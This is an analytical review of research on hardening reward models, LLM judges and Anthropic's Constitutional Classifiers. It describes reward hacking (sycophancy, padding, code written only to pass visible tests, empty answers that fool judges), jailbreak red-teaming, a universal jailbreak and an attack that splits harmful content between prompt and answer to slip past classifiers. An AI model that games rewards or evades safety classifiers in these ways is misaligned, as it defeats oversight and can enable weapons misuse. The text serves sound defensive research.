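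A few reliable labels may help more than additional models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on grade-school mathematics, using as its reward the probability an evaluator model assigned to the solution being correct. After long training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the scores of four different evaluator models did not prevent this, because the policy found empty but confident phrasing that most of them accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly enough. Most chatbot requests have no known correct answer, so the nearest equivalent for Adv-RM would be to have people check a sample of the answers that both models score highly, since its own labels fail on those.

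### Attacks on the hardened model

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacking policy against the latest reward model. The attacks' success rate, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, fell from round to round. This is a better test than replaying old attacks, but every attacking policy came from the same method, and the researchers stopped when that method failed. The reward model may still be vulnerable, because an attack can fail when its own training gets stuck, as probably happened with some KataGo adversaries.

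Training a chatbot against the hardened reward model differs from Adv-RM's own attack, because the chatbot is trained only to score highly and is not steered away from errors that reward models share. The longer run of useful training is therefore the best evidence that the hardening protects against more than that attack. In the synthetic setting, the chatbots' answers also showed little of the growth in length that Eisenstein and colleagues had seen in every member of their ensembles. So Adv-RM can sometimes reduce a fault that reward models commonly share, perhaps because its adversarial answers happened to include long ones.

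Adv-RM's attacking policy also begins as a chatbot and mostly writes readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead searched for gibberish answers, using only the reward model's scores. The reward model they attacked ranked first on RewardBench 2. It scored between 97.6% and 100% of their gibberish answers above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, depending on the variant of the attack. Random gibberish never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the high scores came from the search.

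Zhang and colleagues did not test a reward model hardened with Adv-RM. A second reward model might well have rejected their gibberish answers. If so, Adv-RM could label such answers correctly but would be unlikely to find them. This gap matters less when a reward model is used to train a policy that starts from fluent text and has a KL penalty to keep it there than when it is used as a judge and must score whatever outsiders submit. Zhang and colleagues propose adding their examples to adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues had already trained reward models on several other kinds of attack together.

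## Newer ways to harden reward models and language-model judges

Adv-RM trains a reward model against a single kind of attack. Later researchers have trained on several kinds of attack together, tried to detect exploitation as it happens, edited a reward model's weights directly, and taught judges to reject answers that are certain to be wrong. These researchers varied widely in how hard they then attacked the evaluators they had defended.

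### Training on several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues attacked and hardened reward models and two kinds of search model, dense retrievers and rerankers, in the same way, because all three score texts and fail when a worse text outscores a better one. A dense retriever converts a query and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. A reranker reads the query together with one passage and scores how well they match.

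During training, a program makes one small change to an answer $y$. It adds a typo or moves a word, swaps in a token that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score, or inserts an unrelated sentence. The loss then grows if the changed answer $y'$ outscores the original:

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

With $w=2$, a change that lifts the score from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, and a change that lowers the score adds nothing. Nobody has to label the changed answers. A fourth method slightly shifts the vectors that represent tokens inside the model in the direction that most increases the loss, much as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. The combined recipe uses all four methods.

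The team then ran a new search against every trained model. For each of 100 prompts, the search edited the rejected answers for up to 512 steps, scoring 256 variants at each step, until an edited answer outscored the preferred one. The sentence attack was simpler. It added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all. These are the success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

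| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined, medium strength | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined model did best or tied for best in every column. However, the only attack its training did not imitate, in which a second language model proposes plausible replacement words, still succeeded 97% of the time, though it needed an average of 83 edits, up from 49. Accuracy on ordinary preference tests fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, and in an 8-billion-parameter version it rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

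These success rates depend heavily on how long the attacker searches. In a separate test on a retriever, a short search succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary model and 9% against one strongly trained on typos. A longer search raised those figures to 99.7% and 78%, so the short search had made the trained model look much more robust than it was. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Among three publicly available reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, the one with 3 billion parameters resisted most attacks better than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

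Tamber and colleagues also trained 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbots against reward models built on the same base models. They used KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting point, and those trained against the most strongly hardened model drifted least. They had rescaled all rewards to a common range, so the hardened models' scores were not simply smaller.

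For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared answers to 1,774 prompts. With the smaller penalty, it preferred the policy trained against the medium-strength reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained against the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time, with ties making up the rest. With the larger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small (0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2). High training strength reduced drift further than medium strength, but the judge's preferences between the two did not differ significantly, with medium slightly ahead under one penalty and high slightly ahead under the other.

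A policy in training is an adaptive attacker, so this is a fair test of the reward models, but the optimization was mild. Even the policy trained against the ordinary reward model beat the original Llama chatbot, 55.5% to 39.2%, so reward hacking had not yet outweighed the benefits of training. The runs do not show how the hardened models would perform under optimization strong enough to ruin the answers.

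### A hacker, and an auditor that reads the reward model's internals

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) builds on the observation that a good answer and an exploit can get the same score but produce different activations in the reward model. Its detector, the Auditor, is a small network that takes the activations of the layer just before the score and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine.

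In the first stage, the reward model stays frozen while the Auditor trains against a policy called the Hacker. The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred answers from the original human data. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but not every high-scoring Hacker answer is an exploit, so a filter picks out the suspicious ones. Let $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h_H$ be the internal activity for the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the Hacker's answer to the same prompt, and let $R_w$, $R_l$ and $R_H$ be their scores. The filter computes

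$$C=\cos\big(h_w-h_l,\;h_H-h_l\big),\qquad G=\max\!\Big(0,\frac{R_H-R_w}{|R_w-R_l|}\Big),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G .$$

$G$ is large when the Hacker's answer scores well above the preferred one. $C$ is close to 1 when the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker has probably written a better answer, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C$ is 0.1, the high score comes from something else, and $S$ is 1.8.

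The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus half the natural logarithm of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. An answer loses nothing if the Auditor is certain it is genuine, and 2.3 points if the Auditor gives it a 1% chance. After a warm-up period, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is fooling it, and it also retrains on up to 1,000 old exploits that fooled it.

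In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen too, and a new policy trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer rated 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. (The formula needs positive rewards, since multiplying a negative score by a small fraction would improve it.)

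Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees; padding answers; and code gaming, in which a model writes code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Passed held-out code tests |
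|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses the Hacker's answers for one round of ordinary adversarial training. This reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM did, but the Auditor reduced it further and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues explain that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer during training. This explanation is only half convincing, because the Auditor is frozen during that training and so is also a one-time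 fix.

The Auditor's accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Among high-scoring answers, it wrongly flagged 4–7% of the genuine ones and missed 5–9% of the exploits. Elsewhere the paper reports an AUC (the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit) of 0.79 to 0.84. Error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so one of the test sets must have been easier. This may be partly because the genuine answers in the high-score test came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples.

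Reward hacking spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only on code gaming raised the sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing had rewarded sycophancy, and one trained on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors transferred between sycophancy and length with an AUC of 0.75–0.77, but to or from code gaming with only 0.55–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A sycophancy-trained Auditor still reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. If it could barely recognize those exploits, some of the reduction may come from a weaker reward signal overall rather than detection.

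The Hacker adapted to the Auditor throughout the first stage, so the Auditor faced a stronger opponent in training than most defences do. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can therefore withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. But the second-stage policy had a KL penalty half as large as the Hacker's, so it was freer to move away from normal answers. Nobody trained a new Hacker from scratch against the finished Auditor, the kind of test that KataGo's retrained networks kept failing.

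### Editing the output layer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of a reward model. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum $r=w^{\top}h$, where $h$ is the final layer's activations and $w$ is a fixed vector of weights called the reward head. If one kind of bad answer shifts $h$ in a consistent direction, a developer can remove that direction from $w$ without any training.

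To find such directions, the team built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as an invented court case, a reversed burden of proof or a missing "likely", while keeping the length and style. Law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general benchmark. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Some did far worse on particular patterns, including one 3-billion-parameter model that scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time when the flawed one left out caveats.

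HARVE uses 157 of the professional pairs. For each model, it takes the three or four patterns on which the model does worst and keeps only the pairs that the model gets wrong. It then averages the difference in $h$ between the flawed and sound answers, which gives one direction per pattern. With $P$ as the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw .$$

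The edit multiplies the weight along those directions by $1-\alpha$, so the score no longer depends on them at $\alpha=1$, and any larger value reverses the weight's sign. Liu and colleagues chose a value of $\alpha$ for each model, and the eight values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5 the model penalizes the patterns one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward them.

Liu and colleagues claim that HARVE beats fine-tuning, and it clearly does on the patterns it targets, where it had the highest score for all eight models. The paper's text gives an average gain of 21.1 percentage points over the unedited model and 13.7 over the better fine-tuned version, but its figures for each model average to gains of about 24 and 17 points.

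The claim does not hold on the other patterns. Fine-tuning did better than HARVE on five of the eight models, and on three of those five the edited model did worse than the unedited one, although the paper reports in its text that HARVE improved all eight. The average gain on these patterns, calculated from the same per-model figures, was about 1 point for HARVE and 2 for fine-tuning. HARVE also did well on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, but the team had consulted RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it is not an independent check.

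The fine-tuning was also very light. It used the same 157 pairs mixed with 471 or 785 general ones, a small learning rate and three passes through the data, for a total of fewer than 200 updates. The reward head, the only part HARVE changes, stayed frozen. For several models, this fine-tuning hardly changed the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how HARVE would perform against a full adversarial training programme with thousands of examples and repeated attacks. HARVE's advantage is that it needs very little data. It estimated each direction from about nine pairs on average, and a few from only three.

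Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on fixed answer pairs, not against an attacker, and acknowledge that they did not use them in reinforcement learning. There, the reversed sign could let a policy gain reward by moving the opposite way along the edited directions, for example by adding many caveats. The edit also affects only three or four of the thousand or more directions in $h$, and a policy could exploit errors in the rest.

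### Judges that accept empty answers

Some developers train models on problems with known solutions and use a language model to check the answers. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and its yes-or-no verdict is the whole reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that such a judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer, after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to generic phrases that would normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge was marking them correct.

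The team then gave ten such empty answers, some only a punctuation mark, to various judges on five sets of problems. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
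| The same model after ordinary judge training | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM, the judge in the last row, on an existing set of 160,000 judged answers plus 20,000 bad ones. They made the bad answers by having another model write full solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling it wrong. Unlike Adv-RM, this method needs no second evaluator to supply the label, because the first sentence of a solution almost never gives the answer. Training on the original 160,000 examples had already produced most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B, and the extra data removed most of the remaining errors. A 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, accepting 0.8% of the empty answers on average.

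The added examples barely changed the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of such judges (94.5%, against 95.0% without them), and raised it from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder version, which suggests they did not teach the judge to reject too much. Its agreement with human graders was about the same as GPT-4o's. Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helps without any training. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

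The ten test answers were not in Master-RM's training data, but they were fixed in advance, and nobody had searched for answers that would fool Master-RM. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, came closer to such a test. They used an automated search to find short, natural-looking strings that six general-purpose judges accept as correct answers, then tried the strings on other judges. At least one string from the pool fooled Master-RM on about 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the test set, while Zhao's ten answers almost never did. None of the strings worked when they followed a complete but wrong solution.

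These figures come from attacks developed against other judges, so a search aimed at Master-RM might fool it more often. Another specialized judge accepted none of the transferred strings on a set of competition mathematics problems, but a separate control attack fooled it on 32% of the problems. However, a targeted search does not always find more exploits. When Li and colleagues ran theirs directly on a third specialized judge, nearly all the strings the search found contained the correct answer, and the few real exploits each worked on only one problem.

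They also trained judges to resist these strings. One judge accepted 30% of a held-out set before this training and 32% after training on a random sample of the strings found earlier. When the team instead sorted the strings into nine types and sampled evenly across them, the judge accepted 10% of the held-out set and 12% of 3,954 newly discovered strings. Variety in the training examples mattered more than quantity here, which fits Redwood's trouble with contractors who reused the same trick.

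Li and colleagues then used a hardened judge to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. This tested the finished judge against an adaptive attack, because the policy had to find any weaknesses itself. With the original judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, training collapsed into false rewards in five of ten runs on the competition problems and three of ten on grade-school mathematics. With the hardened judge, training did not collapse in any of the ten runs on each set, though so few runs cannot rule out a collapse rate of up to about one in four.

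## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–2026

Anthropic built harm classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described a first system in 2025 and a second in 2026 that used less compute and was harder to beat. Both learned mainly from examples that language models had generated from a list of written rules. The hardened reward models and judges described so far faced automated attacks, mostly run by the researchers who had built them. Anthropic's classifiers also faced hundreds of outsiders, who could earn up to $35,000 in the later rounds for breaking them.

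### Why universal jailbreaks were the target

Sharma and colleagues were worried about a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. Such a person needs detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up, and the answers have to be reliable because he cannot check them. A jailbreak that extracts one answer is therefore of little use to him, but a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a domain, in effect gives him a model without safeguards.

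To illustrate how partial protection helps, Sharma and colleagues modelled a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. Each step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. With an unguarded model, the chance of finishing is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assumed that a guarded model provides full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then 77%, and $0.77^{50}$ is about two in a million. They put the median reduction at about 100,000-fold, but stress that the calculation is only an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, whereas a real person could recover from some bad answers by asking again.

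### Training data from written rules

Anthropic first tried the simplest form of adversarial training, which was to train the chatbot itself on successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the resulting robustness did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code, much as KataGo's training against one ring-shaped attack had not generalized to others. Anthropic turned to separate classifiers instead.

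The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should block or allow. It allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to assist with any request, writes questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Each example gets its label from the rule that produced it, so nobody has to judge the examples individually.

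Augmentation then turns each example into many. Programs translate or paraphrase it, change the instructions that precede the conversation, or rewrite it in the style of a known jailbreak, and they can combine these changes. The rewrites are meant to preserve the example's meaning, which Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases had often failed to do. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that every generated attack still gets a harmful answer from the helpful-only model, and warn that low-quality attacks can make the classifier worse.

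The rules about harmless content mattered as much as those about harmful content. For the version that covered chemical weapons, the harmless list included ordinary chemistry, ordinary topics outside chemistry, and dangerous topics outside chemistry, such as computer crime, which this classifier was not meant to block. Adding examples from this list improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to keep its false alarms within the limit, and so misses more attacks. Sharma and colleagues also found in early tests that they could reduce false alarms by applying the adversarial training loop to them, which meant looking for topics that a version wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

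For attacks, the part of the first system closest to that loop was automated red-teaming. Anthropic prompted the helpful-only model with descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks for the training set. Redwood's contractors had instead worked from the current classifier's mistakes. The extra data improved the prototype, but Anthropic left it out of the version meant for deployment because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories, which made the boundary harder for the classifier to learn.

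### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model that reads the user's whole prompt and gives its verdict by completing a sentence. It blocks weapons content and any attempt to set up a disguised form of communication, whatever the subject. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and produces a raw score $z_t$ after each token (a word or fragment of a word). Training compares every score with one label for the finished answer.

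Sharma and colleagues considered two ways of turning the scores into a probability. One uses the latest score alone, which makes training stable. The other uses the highest probability so far, which matches how the system works in use, because a user never sees the rest of an answer once the system has cut it off. However, only the highest-scoring token then affects training, which can make it unstable. They therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

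$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier that can stop an answer partway through may do so only after the user has seen harmful text. When Sharma and colleagues cut off answers where the classifier would have stopped them, the visible part was harmful in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. Most of their tests scored whole answers and so did not count harmful text shown before the cutoff.

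### The prototype and its red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues' best-known results come from tests of two quite different versions of the first system. The prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that same model. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours in total. The commonly quoted "more than 3,000 hours" is the conservative end of that estimate.

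The attackers submitted 113 reports. A question counted as answered if the output scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's output on a list of expected details. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best attacker answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

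The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a rate too high for any company to release it as a product. The result shows that a very strict filter is hard to get past.

The researchers also replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against systems with fewer defences. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model and 14% against the ordinary Claude, so training Claude to refuse harmful requests made little difference. The helpful-only model's rate was probably so low because the red-teamers had often reworded the questions until they asked for something else. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

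### The version meant for deployment

For the later version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, narrowed the forbidden topic to chemical weapons, expanded the harmless list and adjusted the thresholds. Running these classifiers increased the model's computation by 23.7%. The input classifier processed nearly all of the extra tokens, because an average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

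The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. They had a larger effect on chemistry questions, blocking an extra 3.4% of everyday ones and 26% of those in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science problems. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones blocked harmless questions because they had learned too little chemistry.

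According to Anthropic's announcement, researchers tested the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, after removing prompts that failed against an unguarded model. Claude gave a harmful answer to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Some of the prompts used techniques absent from the training data, including some designed to evade classifiers. But nobody had developed these attacks against the finished version, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

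People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused too much to be useful, while the usable version had been tested only on a fixed set of prompts. Sharma and colleagues partly closed this gap by retraining their improved classifiers on the prototype's wider list of topics. The retrained classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and blocked more of the replayed prompts than the prototype did. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the prototype because the red-teamers had aimed their attacks at it.

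### The one universal jailbreak

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal jailbreak, but had fed parts of the answer to the model and reworked the approach for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

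Anthropic later wrote that its bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which matches the result of this demonstration. The earlier HackerOne programme had found none in 3,000 hours.

The demonstration was easier for attackers than real misuse would be in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator could investigate users who were repeatedly flagged and fix weaknesses. However, a determined group could spend far longer than a week. The jailbreak also showed that the result against the prototype did not rule out a universal jailbreak.

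### Reading the answer together with the question

In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues again attacked Anthropic's own version of the first design and found a structural flaw. The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attacker could arrange for neither text to look clearly harmful on its own.

Two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, because a model that has to work in an unnatural way reasons less well. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive worse advice than an ordinary user would. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

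Anthropic's remedy is the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer, with the prompt still in view. It needed no new training method. Anthropic took a standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran it on both the prompt and the answer. This used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

Red-teamers again tried to get answers to forbidden questions, this time eight of them. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts. Four of these got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own reports. They found two in the exchange classifier in 226,000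 attempts, one of which got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

### A cheap first stage

Since most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, running the full classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues used a two-stage cascade in which the first model needed about a third as much compute as the second. They set the first model's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second model.

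The cascade should use about $1/3+0.1=0.43$ times as much compute as running the stronger classifier on all traffic. In practice, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but about a threefold saving came from better engineering and a newer second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so to save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost none.

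### The linear probe

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers possible. As Claude processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model uses once and then discards. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b .$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from every layer at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled exchanges. A high $z_t$ means the probe classifies the exchange as harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, computing $z_t$ takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

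The probe is hard to train because each exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, an ordinary loss would train the probe to call that paragraph harmless in one case and harmful in the other, pushing its score towards 50% throughout. Every innocent conversation that began the same way would then look suspicious.

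Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, so that one odd word could not raise the alarm alone. A raw score of 8 among fifteen zeros, for example, becomes 0.5. Second, they weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considered it:

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}} .$$

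The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

In an exchange with two positions whose smoothed scores are −3 and 3, the second position gets 99.75% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, so the low score at the opening is barely penalized. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.55. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.04 because the second score is a confident false alarm, which in use would have cut off the rest of the answer. Scoring everything as harmless doesn't keep the loss low, because the weights always add up to one. A harmful exchange with a score of −3 throughout still has a loss of about 3.05.

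The team trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the classifiers' training examples. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, written by people whose attacks were not in the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. This was better than the small first-stage model and nearly as good as the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Probes did worse if they read fewer layers, were trained without smoothing or weighting, or were trained with the gradual method that Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier. The probe's main drawback was that it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

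### Why two kinds of detector did better than one

Cunningham and colleagues then combined detectors by averaging their raw scores. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier missed far fewer attacks together than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller language model, which takes much more compute than a probe, helped only a little.

As with ensembles of reward models, the gain from combining detectors depends on how much their mistakes differ. On attacks, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two language models' scores had with each other. All of these detectors learned from the same written rules, but the language models take the text of the conversation as input, while the probe uses Claude's internal activations as it processes that text. Giving detectors different inputs may therefore do more to make their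 mistakes differ than training them differently.

The gain may be overstated because the team chose the weights of each combination on the same attacks it used for the test, though equal weights did almost as well. The attacks were also old, and nobody had adapted them to the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a probe is harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues report no attack aimed at the probe alone.

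In the finished system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is then 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute, should reduce the cascade's compute from about 0.43 to 0.055, matching the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Because a probe reads the activations of one particular model, Anthropic has to train a new one for each model it guards.

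### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed all four systems and report the following results. The compute column shows how much compute it takes to run the classifiers, with the older design set at 100.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
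| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newer classifiers use 3.5% as much compute as the older ones, and Anthropic estimates that they add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

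The evidence on robustness is thinner. The older design was probably weaker than its successors, since attackers also found four strategies that got it to answer every question. The other three systems had too few known vulnerabilities to rank. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one in the final system is not evidence of improvement. That one took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest success against any other system but shorter than the cascade's average of 33 hours.

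Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the later results more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the payment for attacks that answered only some of the questions. This gave people less reason to look for such attacks, even though one that answers six of eight counts as a high-risk vulnerability. The attackers also faced different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

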